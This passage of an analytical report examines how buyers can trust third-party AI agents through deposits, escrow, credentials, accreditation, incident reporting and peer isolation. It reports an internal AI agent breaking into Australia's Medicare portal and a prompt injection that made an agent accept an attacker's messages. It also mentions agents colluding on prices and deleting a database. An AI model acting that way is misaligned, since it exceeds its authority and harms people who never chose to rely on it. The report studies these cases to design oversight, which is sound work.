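A deposit can deter theft without making the translator worth hiring. If 15 points of the company's 25% doubt are about dishonesty and 10 are about incompetence, a deposit large enough to deter theft raises p only to 0.9, where the company breaks even. The company does better if the forfeited money goes to the victim, as Hu and Rong recommend, because this also lowers L.

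Hu and Rong advise making deposits proportional to the potential harm. This is sensible for compensation but can be wrong for deterrence, which depends on the cheat's gain and the chance of detection. A deposit of 90 would cover the company's whole loss but would not deter the firm, which would gain 50 by cheating and forfeit an average of 22.5.

The formula fails for harm that nobody detects. If the company has a one in a hundred chance of tracing a leak to the translation firm, the deposit would have to exceed 5,000, which is far too much for a job worth 10. If the chance is zero, no deposit is large enough. Stakes are therefore weakest at protecting confidentiality, which is also the hardest property for a buyer to observe. The firm may also get its deposit back after a week and still have the contract on its disk a year later.

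Some harms are also larger than any deposit the firm could raise. An operator that wants to ruin the company for political reasons may be willing to lose the deposit, and the threat of losing it doesn't deter a hijacked agent. A firm that only wants money can still profit from theft if one deposit covers several customers. If a deposit of 201 protects ten customers and the firm robs them all, it gains 500 and loses at most 201.

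Larger deposits solve some of these problems but put small firms at a disadvantage. A wealthy operator can keep 2,000 on deposit while it serves ten customers, but a new one would have to borrow the money or turn customers away. Hu and Rong warn that this could concentrate an agent economy among the operators with the most resources. Arbiters may also take deposits by mistake. If they do so in 2% of honest jobs, a deposit of 200 costs an honest firm an average of 4 per job, possibly more than its profit.

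Someone also has to establish that misconduct occurred. In Tomašev and colleagues' scheme, the translator puts money into escrow before starting, and the job is treated as successful unless the buyer objects within a set period. To object, the buyer has to post a matching bond, which discourages false complaints. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. The company can't read the original contract, so it may discover the error long after the period has ended. The scheme would then lower the translator's reputation but not take its deposit.

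### Whether control replaces trust

All these arrangements let the company rely on a translator it has only moderate confidence in. Philosophers disagree about whether they support trust or do without it. Baier described trust as a "fragile plant" that may not survive "inspection of its roots". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with someone who trusts a friend to drive straight home and then secretly follows the whole way. The trust seems to have gone, even if the friend never finds out. Buying extra insurance before lending a teenager the car seems different, because a parent can prepare for an accident without monitoring the teenager's driving.

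According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Partha Dasgupta holds that we trust others before we can monitor them. Both Dasgupta and Baier think trusting someone means leaving them some discretion. On this view, the company trusts the translator less with each restriction it adds, and if it controlled an agent's every step, it would have nothing left to trust the agent with.

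In *How much do you trust me?*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023) propose a way to measure trust. They treat trust as reliance with a positive expectation and little monitoring, so its intensity depends on the trustor's expectation and the resources it plans to spend on supervision. For example, three hours a week spent supervising a doctoral student can be valued in wages. They cite Baier's later remark that trust involves "economizing on monitoring", but note that her earlier work stressed vulnerability instead.

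The threshold calculation explains why agents usually monitor less when they trust more. With the human checker from the table, the company should decline if its belief is below 0.63. Between 0.63 and 0.96, it should hire the translator and pay for the check. Above 0.96, it should hire the translator without the check, because failures are so rare that checking costs more than it saves.

But the amount of checking is an imperfect measure of the belief. Suppose two companies both believe the translator is 92% reliable. The first has the contract checked because a check costs it 3, while the second doesn't because it would have to pay 8. Loi and colleagues' approach would credit the second company with more trust. It seems clearer to say that both companies trust the translator equally, and that the second checks less only because checking costs it more.

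In *Trust and control*, Castelfranchi and Falcone accept that control is opposed to trust in the narrow sense, meaning trust in the other agent's own willingness and competence. But they argue that a trustor needs enough confidence in the whole arrangement, and that control can provide it when trust in the agent alone is not enough. Control can also increase trust in the agent itself by making the agent more willing or more effective, though in other circumstances it makes the agent less reliable.

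They distinguish control that influences the agent from control that limits the damage after something goes wrong. For example, a deposit influences a translator, while having a second translator on standby limits the damage if the first one fails. Both kinds require further trust, for example in whoever does the monitoring or in the authority that would impose a penalty.

James models influence by giving each agent a dislike of breaking its promises. Suppose the translation firm would save 6 by skimping on the work, but dislikes skimping as much as losing 4. If nobody checks, it skimps. If the company detects skimping a quarter of the time and then withholds a fee of 12, the firm also faces an average loss of 3. The total of 7 now exceeds the saving of 6, so the firm does the job properly, even though it dislikes skimping no more than before.

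James adds that an agent who performs under monitoring is by definition not trustworthy, because nobody trusted it. This oddly makes trustworthiness depend on whether anyone happened to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a better reason for caution: many would say that an employer who treats women well only because he fears the law is reliable but not trustworthy. A buyer may not care about the distinction while the penalty is in force, but it will once the firm gets its deposit back.

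Control can also drive out trust by making good behaviour weaker evidence of trustworthiness. Dasgupta (1988), in *Trust as a Commodity*, treats reputation as a capital asset in which both honest and dishonest people invest, so both may behave honestly for different reasons. If a large deposit makes every translator perform, ten good jobs show that the deposit works but reveal little about how the translator would behave without it. A company that removes its safeguards after a series of good jobs is relying on evidence from conditions that no longer hold. It could instead remove them gradually, starting with jobs where a failure would do little harm.

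Baier's worry about inspection probably applies less to software agents than to friends, because a translation program, for example, shows no obvious sign of resenting an audit. Its operator might still raise the price or refuse the job, especially if the audit would reveal its methods to a possible competitor.

### "Trustless" systems

Developers of blockchain systems often call an arrangement "trustless" if the parties can deal with each other without knowing anything about each other's character. ERC-8004, the standard behind the public agent registry, is titled "Trustless Agents". Hu and Rong recommend that designers "start trustless, then relax", adding only as many assumptions as a task requires. In their scheme, an agent's own claims are enough for answering public queries, while small reversible payments require signed requests and small deposits. Consequential actions require proofs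 or attested hardware, plus a deposit or insurance that matches the worst possible loss. Life-critical tasks also require human approval and insurance for the whole organisation.

The label is nearly accurate for some tasks. Tomašev and colleagues use it for delegation in which the buyer can check the result, such as a formal mathematical proof. A buyer with a sound proof checker loses almost nothing if a stranger sends a bad proof, so L and the threshold are both close to zero. The buyer still relies on the checker and on the computer that runs it.

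Suppose a program on a blockchain holds the firm's deposit and pays the company 80 if a panel finds the translation faulty. If the panel recognises a faulty translation 90% of the time and the program pays out correctly 99% of the time, the company recovers about 71 on average when the translation is faulty and loses about 19. The threshold is then 0.65, so the company needs much less confidence in the translator than before. It still needs some, and the 90% and 99% figures are themselves beliefs about the panel and the program.

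So the "trustless" arrangement moves much of the trust rather than removing it. Hu and Rong describe technical limits on agents as shifting trust "from the agent to the framework". Proofs and attestation likewise shift it to cryptography and chip manufacturers. The translation firm also has to rely on the framework, since a dishonest buyer could reject good work and hope the panel agrees.

Moving trust can be an improvement. Thousands of buyers may use the same escrow program, so it is more worthwhile to examine thoroughly than a translation agent that each buyer uses once. Buyers can also judge the panel's competence from its past rulings. But a flaw in the shared program exposes all those buyers together, whereas a dishonest translator harms only its own customers. And if the translator leaks a price to a competitor, no program can undo the leak.

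### Calibrated trust

Whether the company relies on a translator or a panel, it needs calibrated trust, which means trust that matches how trustworthy the trustee actually is. Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, call this "appropriate" trust. In their example, someone who trusts an incompetent driver may have an accident, and someone who distrusts a good driver may have to walk.

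At the original threshold of 0.9, if the company believes the translator is 95% reliable when it is actually 75% reliable, the company hires it and loses 15 per job on average. If the company believes the translator is 75% reliable when it is actually 95% reliable, the company turns it away and forgoes an average gain of 5. Excessive trust costs more here because a failure loses much more than a success earns. For a cheap job with a large potential benefit, excessive suspicion could easily cost more.

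An error in estimating an agent's reliability does no immediate harm if it doesn't change the decision to rely on that agent. A company that requires more than 80% reliability will correctly decline a contract with a translator it believes is 80% reliable but is really 60% reliable. The same error would matter if the translation firm offered to repay most of the loss, because the company would then accept terms that didn't protect it enough.

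A belief about reliability can also be correct on average but wrong for every agent. Suppose half of all translators are 95% reliable and the other half are 55% reliable. A company that expects 75% from each of them turns them all away, so it never earns the average of 5 per job that the more reliable half would have brought. Calibration, as used here, requires telling the two groups apart.

Centeio Jorge and colleagues state the relation between the belief and the property formally. They write x for the trustor, y for the trustee, TW for trustworthiness and B for a belief:

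T(x, y) = Bₓ(TWᵧ(x)).

TWᵧ(x) is y's trustworthiness towards x. The trust of x in y is x's belief about TWᵧ(x), and it is appropriate when that belief equals the actual value. Trustworthiness depends on the trustor x because y may be well disposed towards one party and not another.

They then divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity, a scheme from research on organisations. All three depend on the task and the surroundings, and benevolence and integrity also depend on the trustor. The trustor estimates each one and takes a weighted sum. With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, a translator that scores 0.9 for ability, 0.3 for benevolence and 0.6 for integrity gets 0.69.

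The weighted sum is probably the weakest part of the scheme. With these weights, an excellent translator with no integrity could still score 0.7, though the company shouldn't send it anything confidential. The sum also isn't a probability, so the company can't compare it directly with a threshold of 0.9. The basic equation doesn't depend on the weighted sum, and a trustor could use a beta estimate instead.

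Centeio Jorge and colleagues designed the equations for teams of humans and machines, where each side's trust affects the other's behaviour. In one example, a car's software gives a human driver instructions and takes over when there is danger. To judge whether the driver will follow an instruction, the software has to estimate whether the driver trusts it, which is a belief about a belief. It also needs an accurate estimate of its own abilities, so it can correct a driver who trusts it too much or too little.

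In an open system, this last ability can help or harm. Centeio Jorge and colleagues note that an agent could win more trust either by becoming more trustworthy or by changing how others perceive it. An honest translator that knows its limits can warn the company that it translates Portuguese poorly, while a dishonest one with the same insight into the company's beliefs can tell which doubts to ease. The researchers also concede that it is hard to define or measure when a belief about an agent's trustworthiness is accurate enough.

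Some philosophers deny that trust has to be a belief. Parents may lend a teenager the car while half expecting trouble, in the hope that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. In this report's terms, the parents rely on the teenager without trusting them, and the improvement is part of what they hope to gain. A buyer might similarly give a promising new translator work that it isn't quite ready for.

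### Trust as a private threshold

Tomašev and colleagues use "trust" in two ways. They first define it as the delegator's degree of belief that the other agent can do a task within the stated constraints and according to the unstated intent. They then describe it as a "private, context-dependent threshold" that the delegator sets, and distinguish it from reputation, which is a public and verifiable history of an agent's reliability. An agent with an excellent reputation may therefore fail to meet the threshold for a high-stakes task.

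The two definitions describe different quantities. When the firm agreed to repay 80, the company's threshold fell from 0.9 to 0.5 while its belief stayed at 0.75. If trust were the threshold, the company's trust would have changed even though its view of the translator had not. A more cautious buyer has a higher threshold, so it would also have more trust, which is the opposite of what the word normally means. And a threshold can't be calibrated to the translator's reliability, because it depends on the buyer's own gains and losses. Tomašev and colleagues themselves describe calibration as matching trust to a delegatee's true capabilities, which makes sense only if trust is a belief.

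Their distinction is still useful if "trust" means only the belief, and the threshold is treated separately. Two buyers can read the same public record and rightly make different decisions. They may also form different beliefs from it, for example if one knows that half the reviewers are the translator's relatives.

Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent can keep its public record clean by accepting only easy, low-risk jobs. They suggest replacing a single score with signed credentials for particular skills, such as legal translation. More trusted agents would then get more freedom and less supervision.

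The proposal makes delegation depend on the task as well as the agent. Work that is hard to verify needs a more trusted agent or closer oversight, and work with irreversible effects needs stricter safeguards. If nobody can verify the result of a task precisely, the delegator should divide the task into smaller parts until somebody can verify each one. The company could have the contract translated clause by clause and check each translation separately. But a term may have one meaning in clause 2 and another in clause 40 even though both translations look correct, and confidentiality can't be divided this way.

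All this checking and negotiating takes effort, c, which raises the threshold to (L + c)/(G + L). For a canteen menu with a gain and a loss of 1 each, safeguards that take an effort of 2 would raise the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5. A probability can't exceed 1, so the job would never be worth delegating with full safeguards. Tomašev and colleagues therefore let short, predictable and unimportant tasks skip the procedure.

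After the work starts, the delegator keeps updating its estimates and reconsidering whether to rely on the agent. It may switch to another agent partway through, taking into account what would be lost by switching. A system that immediately withdrew an agent's permissions when its reputation suddenly dropped would stop a hijacked agent quickly, but it would also let a competitor interrupt an honest agent's work by posting false complaints.

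Finally, the translation agent may pass part of the contract to another agent that the company has never assessed. Under the proposal, the company would hold the translation firm responsible for the whole job, and the firm would seek compensation from its subcontractor. For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues add "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. A small firm might accept liability for far more than it could pay, so the company would still have to estimate how much of its 90 it could recover.

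## Governing an ecosystem that no one controls

The company can recover its losses from a translation firm only if it can find the firm and a court or arbiter can make the firm pay. The company can't arrange either by itself. Who can arrange them depends on how much governance the two firms' agents share, and Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three settings on that basis.

| | One organisation governs every agent | Several organisations share rules | No common authority |
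|---|---|---|---|
| What trust can rest on | Direct knowledge of each agent's design and settings | An agreement, and whoever enforces it | Claims the buyer can verify, or else inference from behaviour |
| Who admits agents | The organisation | The members, or a mediator such as a marketplace | Nobody, so each party chooses whom to deal with |
| Who inspects them | The organisation, which can read every log | Each member inspects its own agents, and a shared monitor watches the traffic between them | Each operator inspects its own agents, and outsiders see only what those agents show them |
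| Who suspends them | The organisation | The mediator or the members | Each party can only stop dealing with an agent |
| Who compensates for losses | The organisation bears its own | Whoever the agreement names | The operator, if a court can identify and reach it |

Suppose the company runs its own translation agent. Its staff chose the model, wrote the instructions and can switch the agent off, so they have much better evidence about it than any outsider. They still can't predict how the model will handle an unusual clause. The company may also be wrong about which setting it is in. If a supplier's sales team starts answering messages through an agent, then without the company changing anything, its agents are dealing with one the company doesn't govern.

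In the second setting, the company might hire the translator through a marketplace whose members have all signed the same terms. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because the countries share rules. A marketplace can make agents take a joint test before admission and exclude those that misbehave. The company then depends on the marketplace to enforce its terms, which it may not do if it earns a commission on every translation and the offender is its busiest seller.

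The public directory where the purchasing agent found the translator belongs to the third setting. Reid and colleagues warn that a stranger's trustworthiness may be unknowable there, because a hostile agent can behave well for as long as it needs to. They describe two ways for an organisation to operate there. It can restrict its own agent so tightly that a hostile partner can do little harm, which works for answering questions about a product catalogue but not for translating a confidential contract. Or it can adopt voluntary standards and deal mainly with others that do the same. They call the second approach polycentric governance, meaning governance by several independent authorities in the same domain.

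Laws still apply in a system with no common authority. The translation firm, for example, has to obey the courts of its own country. But the company may not know which firm runs the agent, and a court in one country may have no power over a firm in another.

A deal can also move from the second setting to the third. Suppose the translation agent proposes finishing the negotiation on a chat service outside the marketplace. If the purchasing agent agrees, the marketplace can no longer monitor the deal, and its dispute process may not apply. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs used a prompt injection to make an agent open a new chat connection and accept messages from an attacker.

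### Identities that lead to an operator

An agent's identity helps the company recover a loss only if it leads to someone responsible for the agent. A government company register, an agent platform, a bank or an independent certificate authority could all issue these identities. Platforms can already issue them to the agents they host, but Reid and colleagues point out that an agent running on its owner's computer has no comparable issuer, and that a platform has no commercial reason to serve agents it doesn't control. They also report that security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, an average of nearly 90 agents each.

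Much of the technology is ready. Web Bot Auth lets an agent identify itself in the requests it sends to websites. The holder of a decentralised identifier can prove control of it without a central registry, and an issuer can attach credentials to it. In August 2026, however, Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted issuer of credentials for agents. If suppliers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google implement the standards differently, it is also unclear which institution would make the versions work together.

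Reid and colleagues take Let's Encrypt as their model for an issuer. It made secure web connections nearly universal by giving out free certificates automatically. Agents are a harder case because software can check in seconds that an applicant controls a web domain, but finding out who is responsible for an agent may require company records from another country. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body could take this on with government funding, and report that none has done so.

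Payment networks have made more progress, because banks already know who their customers are. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets holders of Commonwealth Bank debit cards and Westpac credit cards authorise an agent to make purchases. The merchant and both banks can tell that an agent made the payment. Visa and Stripe launched similar services at about the same time. These services mainly help the seller. The translation firm would learn that the purchasing agent has permission to pay, but the company would learn little about how well the translation agent works.

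An issuer can fail by being careless or by being captured. A careless issuer might give one operator fifty identities, which is enough for a Sybil attack. If the largest translation firm gained control of the issuer, it could delay its rivals' applications.

Even an honest issuer creates a privacy problem. If the purchasing agent shows the company's name with every request, a competitor that runs a translation agent may learn that the company is negotiating with a Portuguese supplier. The issuer could instead confirm that it knows the operator and reveal the name only if a court orders it to, but its records would then be a target for theft.

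### Accrediting the assessors

The association of legal translators that tested the translation agent may be careless, so someone has to assess the assessors too. Suppose half of all translation agents are good. A strict assessor passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, so 90% of the agents it certifies are good. A lenient assessor passes every good agent and 80% of the bad ones, so only 56% of the agents it certifies are good. If buyers can't tell the two certificates apart, the strict one is worth no more to a seller than the lenient one, and bad agents will apply to the lenient assessor.

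An accreditor could prevent this by sending each assessor some agents with known faults and counting how many the assessor passes. A government, a professional body or a group of insurers could act as the accreditor. Insurers have a good reason to be strict, because they pay when a certified agent fails. An accreditor funded by the assessors has a reason to be lenient, and its mistakes affect every certificate those assessors issue.

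Accreditors of agent assessors would currently have little to work from. Reid and colleagues say the field still lacks standard methods for testing systems of interacting agents, particularly agents with different owners. Australia plans to have its AI Safety Institute assess models independently, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Australian Computer Society, which publishes Information Age, responded that the government should set capability requirements for the people who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. A test of the model alone would miss faults in the translation firm's harness and file storage.

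### Publishing incidents

When the translation agent leaks a contract, other customers would benefit from knowing, but the firm would rather they didn't find out. Several public collections of AI incidents exist, including the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Reid and colleagues note that these collections record harms only after they become public. The collections therefore contain dramatic cases, such as a coding agent that deleted a live database, but few of the subtler failures that organisations regularly find and fix internally.

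Voluntary reports can also mislead buyers. Suppose one translation firm has ten failures and reports eight, while another has thirty and reports three. The second firm looks safer because it is less candid. Mandatory reporting corrects this only if someone checks for unreported failures and the penalty for hiding a failure exceeds the business a firm would lose by reporting it. A confidential collector could receive more reports than a public one, because reporting would do less damage to a firm's reputation, but buyers would have to rely on the collector's warnings without seeing the evidence.

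The collector also has to decide when to publish. If it describes a security hole before the firm fixes it, attackers can use the description. If it waits for every firm to finish repairs, customers keep sending contracts to an agent that leaks them.

### Revoking credentials

An issuer that learns of a leak can withdraw the agent's credential, but the withdrawal protects only buyers that hear about it. Reid and colleagues give an example of a similar message arriving too late. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, then realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. By then the agent has been negotiating for days, and because it checked its authority only at the start, it commits the company to a price above the new limit. The company's only practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

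In an open system, an issuer can't contact everyone who might check a credential. The usual solution is to make credentials expire quickly. If an issuer discovers misconduct at a random point in a credential's life, a buyer that never checks for revocation remains exposed for half that life on average. That is about 45 days for a three-month credential and 12 hours for a one-day credential.

Short credential lifetimes make everyone more dependent on the issuer. Renewing a million credentials every day takes about 12 renewals per second, which should be manageable, since the directory prototype by Zhang and colleagues handled more than 19,000 registrations per second. But if the issuer goes offline for more than a day, every honest agent loses its credential. Reid and colleagues add that frequent renewal is poorly suited to long-running agents.

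The body that revokes has considerable power. In Zhang and colleagues' design, the central root keeps no records of individual agents, so when it withdraws a malicious registry, the honest agents in that registry also disappear from search results. The root could reduce the harm by giving them a few days to register elsewhere, though a malicious agent could also register elsewhere in that time.

Platforms would have to act together to stop a stolen key or a poisoned tool that many of them use. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, rules that pause trading when prices move too far. Reid and colleagues found no equivalent across agent platforms, and it is unclear whether an operator that halted everyone's work would be legally protected from claims for the interruption.

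### Settling disputes and assigning liability

Suppose the company says the translation agent changed a delivery date, and the firm says the company's agent supplied the wrong file. Each party's log covers only its own side. Reid and colleagues recommend that each participant sign the records of its own agents' actions, so that it can't change its account later, and that a shared identity system connect the records.

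The two sides may also agree on what happened but disagree about what it means. One agent might treat "delivery" as the moment a file is sent, and the other as the moment the customer accepts it. A marketplace can define such terms in advance and name an arbiter. It can also impose a cooling-off period in which a person can cancel a deal, though cancelling can't undo a leak. Without a marketplace, the parties have to rely on a contract or a court. An arbiter that depends on large sellers for its income may favour them, so the rules should let the losing side appeal to someone else.

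A software agent has no money of its own and can't fear dismissal, so the law has to make a person or an organisation liable. This is difficult when several agents contribute to a failure. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that an agent carries out without question. Suppose the purchasing agent asks for a translation "in plain language", the translation agent tells a subcontractor to "simplify the legal wording", and the subcontractor drops an important exception. Each instruction looks harmless, so no agent questions it. If each firm is liable only for its own step, the company may recover nothing.

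The law could instead make the translation firm liable for the whole job, as in the delegation scheme by Tomašev and colleagues. But the firm would then prefer subcontractors large enough to repay it, which would be another obstacle for newcomers.

Some agents may have no operator left to sue, because a firm can close while its agent keeps running on prepaid computers. Reid and colleagues leave it to lawyers and lawmakers to decide whether such an agent should be a legal person. Legal personhood would help a victim only if the agent owned something. A deposit paid by the operator before launch and held until the agent shuts down would be more useful.

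### Central, federated and overlapping authorities

One central authority could perform all these functions. Alternatively, groups of organisations could govern their own members, or many independent authorities could serve the same agents.

| | Central authority | Federations | Overlapping authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single points of failure | The authority itself | Each federation's shared rules and systems | None, unless the authorities share a supplier or a laboratory |
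| Entry barriers | One application, but a refusal shuts the agent out everywhere | Existing members may have to approve a competitor | A refused agent can apply elsewhere, but buyers may ask for several approvals |
| Privacy | One body may be able to connect all of an agent's dealings | Members can limit what they share | Each body knows less, but more bodies hold data |
| Speed | One decision can take effect everywhere | Fast among members, slow between federations | Each authority has to decide for itself |

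Buhnova warns that if a central authority fails, trust can collapse throughout the ecosystem. A distributed scheme avoids this but depends on every agent calculating and passing on its opinions honestly. Buhnova also describes mixed schemes, such as local authorities that exchange information with each other.

A central authority would also need acceptance across borders. Zhang and several co-authors work at the China Internet Network Information Center, and their example agent has a registry name ending in .cn. American or European operators might well refuse to let a Chinese institution decide which registries are recognized, and Chinese operators might refuse an American one. The most likely result is several root authorities, and an agent serving customers everywhere would have to satisfy all of them.

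Federations have an advantage in privacy because members can agree on exactly what to exchange. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Swift, the banking network, in which 13 banks jointly improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Translation firms could similarly warn each other about a new prompt injection without revealing whose contract contained it.

How well overlapping authorities work depends on how buyers combine their verdicts. Suppose three authorities assess each agent independently. Each authority refuses 10% of good agents and approves 5% of bad ones.

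| The buyer requires | Good agents refused | Bad agents accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Any one approval | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| At least two approvals | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three approvals | 27.1% | 0.01% |

Requiring approval from two of the three authorities admits fewer bad agents and rejects fewer good ones than relying on a single authority. Accepting any one approval makes entry easier for newcomers but lets a dishonest operator seek out the weakest authority, while requiring all three excludes more than a quarter of good agents. These figures assume that the authorities' judgments are independent. If all three send agents to the same laboratory, their approvals give the buyer only one opinion.

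Requiring approval from two unrelated authorities would probably be the best rule for the company's contract. But it doesn't work for emergencies, because waiting for a second authority to confirm that an agent is leaking contracts gives the agent time to leak more. In those cases, a single authority could suspend the agent briefly, and a second would have to agree to extend the suspension.

### Isolating misbehaving agents

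Authorities can't watch everything, so Buhnova proposes that the agents watch each other. They would detect a peer's misbehaviour as it happened and isolate the offender before it could do harm. Buhnova compares this to an immune response.

An offending agent that only provides information or services is easy to isolate, because other agents can stop using it. The purchasing agent, for example, can ignore a translator that its peers have caught leaking. A dangerous vehicle is harder to isolate because other cars still have to share the road with it, and an authority may have to restrict what it can do.

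The main objection is that the agents will often isolate innocent agents by mistake. Suppose 100 of 10,000 agents are malicious, and a detection method catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It flags 95 malicious agents and 495 innocent ones, so 84% of the agents it isolates are innocent. In the abstract, Buhnova calls the proposed defence an "auto-immune response". The term fits this outcome, because in medicine it describes an attack on the body's own healthy tissue.

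Requiring reports from two independent observers would help a great deal, because the method would then flag about 90 malicious agents and 25 innocent ones. But one attacker with two identities can supply both reports about a competitor, so the observers must have different operators. Peer detection therefore depends on someone issuing identities properly.

Buhnova acknowledges the risk of misjudgement and recommends restricting an agent's functions in proportion to the suspicion instead of shutting it out. The ecosystem should also collect evidence that can justify a contested decision or correct a mistaken one. *Trust Management between Systems*, a page by Buhnova's research group Lasaris at Masaryk University, distinguishes evidence from before an incident, which can help predict misbehaviour, from evidence from afterwards, which can identify its source. It lists reparation and redemption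 among the mechanisms to study, and says there is limited understanding of what such governance would look like.

An appeal process for the translation firm might work as follows:

1. A marketplace that receives two independent reports of leaks stops the agent from accepting confidential documents but lets it go on translating menus.
2. It tells the firm which jobs the reports concern and preserves the logs from both sides.
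3. The restriction ends after a week unless someone who had no part in the first decision examines the evidence and extends it.
4. If the reports turn out to be false, the marketplace restores the agent's reputation and tells everyone who received the warning. The false reporters pay for the lost business.
5. If the reports are true, the firm can apply again after it has fixed the fault and passed a new test.

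Letting the agent continue with harmless work also gives it a way to show that it has improved.

The appeal conflicts with Reid and colleagues' advice to keep the exact triggers for automatic restrictions secret, so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. A firm can't answer an accusation it isn't allowed to see. The marketplace could show the firm the evidence about its own jobs and let only the independent reviewer see the detection rule. The firm would then have to trust the reviewer, but it wouldn't have to accept an unexplained score.

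### People who never chose to rely on an agent

The company and the translation firm can negotiate with each other, but a bad translation may also harm people who had no say in it. Suppose the supply contract is for hospital refrigerators, and the translation agent gets a storage temperature wrong. A good translation is worth $10,000 to the company, while a bad one costs the company $10,000 and does patients harm that a court would value at $80,000.

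If the company considers only its own gains and losses, it should hire any translator that is more than 50% reliable. On average, a translator that is 75% reliable earns the company $5,000 but costs the patients $20,000, for a combined loss of $15,000. If the company had to compensate the patients, its possible loss would rise to $90,000 and it would need 90% reliability. Perfectly calibrated trust doesn't prevent this harm, because the company can be right about the translator's reliability and still ignore the patients' losses.

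Some victims never find out that they have lost anything. Reid and colleagues discuss pricing agents that learn to keep prices high without communicating with each other. They cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing software, which did not use language models. The operators have no reason to report this because they profit from it, and drivers can't complain because they don't know they would otherwise have paid less.

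In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then hacked into the Medicare portal, which Services Australia runs, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

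OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Reputation scores, credentials and deposits help a party decide whether to rely on an agent, but neither Services Australia nor the patients whose care the statistics describe had chosen to deal with this one.

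The dates show where a reporting rule would help:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
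| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

If a rule had required companies to notify victims within three days of discovering an incident, the warning would have arrived almost four weeks earlier. The rule would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently hadn't noticed the breach. Such a rule also works only if the recipient reads the warning and passes it on quickly. The email went unread for almost 36 hours, and the Prime Minister's office and the government's main cybersecurity and AI safety bodies didn't learn of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

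Shortening the first period requires better monitoring, which audits could help with. An auditor could plant simulated break-ins and measure how many the company detects and how quickly. Reading agents' records at random wouldn't work, because real break-ins may be too rare. OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of test and training runs. If one run in a billion contained a break-in, an auditor who read a million of them would have a 0.1% chance of finding it. The auditor could also check whether internal agents can reach outside computers at all. An audit that covered only released models would have missed the agent behind this breach.

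The Australian government responded in November with plans for a dedicated AI safety regulator. According to Information Age, the regulator could impose significant penalties on AI companies that break mandatory safety and security rules, refuse independent checks of their models, or fail to report cybersecurity incidents to the government quickly. The government also accepted 18 recommendations from the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led.

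These plans were not yet law in late 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the third recommendation, that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" for misaligned behaviour, cyber incidents involving agents and similar events. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date. The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027.

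The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended a break-in. The proposed offence applies to developers, so it might not cover a translation firm that carelessly deploys somebody else's model. Punishing a developer also doesn't compensate the people its agent has harmed unless the law gives them a claim.

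These rules would give people outside the deal the kind of protection that a contract gives the company. They would let somebody inspect the agent on outsiders' behalf, ensure that outsiders hear about failures, and give the operator a reason to consider losses other than its own. Most of this depends on a regulator that can understand the evidence, so the Australian Computer Society's question about who will do the testing is important.

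### Policies that raise trustworthiness and policies that only raise trust

One way to tell these policies apart is to ask what each would change if no customer knew about it. If a law requires translation firms to delete contracts after delivery, and inspectors enforce it, the contracts are safer even if no customer knows about the law. If a trade body lets any firm that signs a pledge display a "responsible agent" badge, almost nothing changes unless customers see the badge. When they do, it raises their trust in good and bad firms equally.

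The same announcement can contain both kinds of policy. In *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, White reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to Australian members of parliament and set out new internal measures to deal with rogue agents. The apology could make the public more confident but can't stop an agent from breaking into a website. The measures might, but outsiders would need independent checks to find out. Likewise, Defence Minister Richard Marles told Australians to feel enormous confidence in the agencies that protect government computers, based on a review that the government had not published in full at the time.

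Incident reporting may make agents more trustworthy but less trusted. If a new law increases published incidents from 20 a year to 200, agents will look ten times as dangerous even if they have become slightly safer, and a government that judged the law by opinion polls would repeal it.

Accreditation improves agents indirectly, by helping buyers choose good ones, which gives bad firms that lose customers a reason to improve. A public guarantee for losses from certified agents could have the opposite effect. Buyers would rely on those agents more and check them less, so a careless firm would be less likely to lose customers. The government could avoid some of this by covering only outsiders, such as the hospital patients, who had no chance to check the agents, and recovering the money from the operator.

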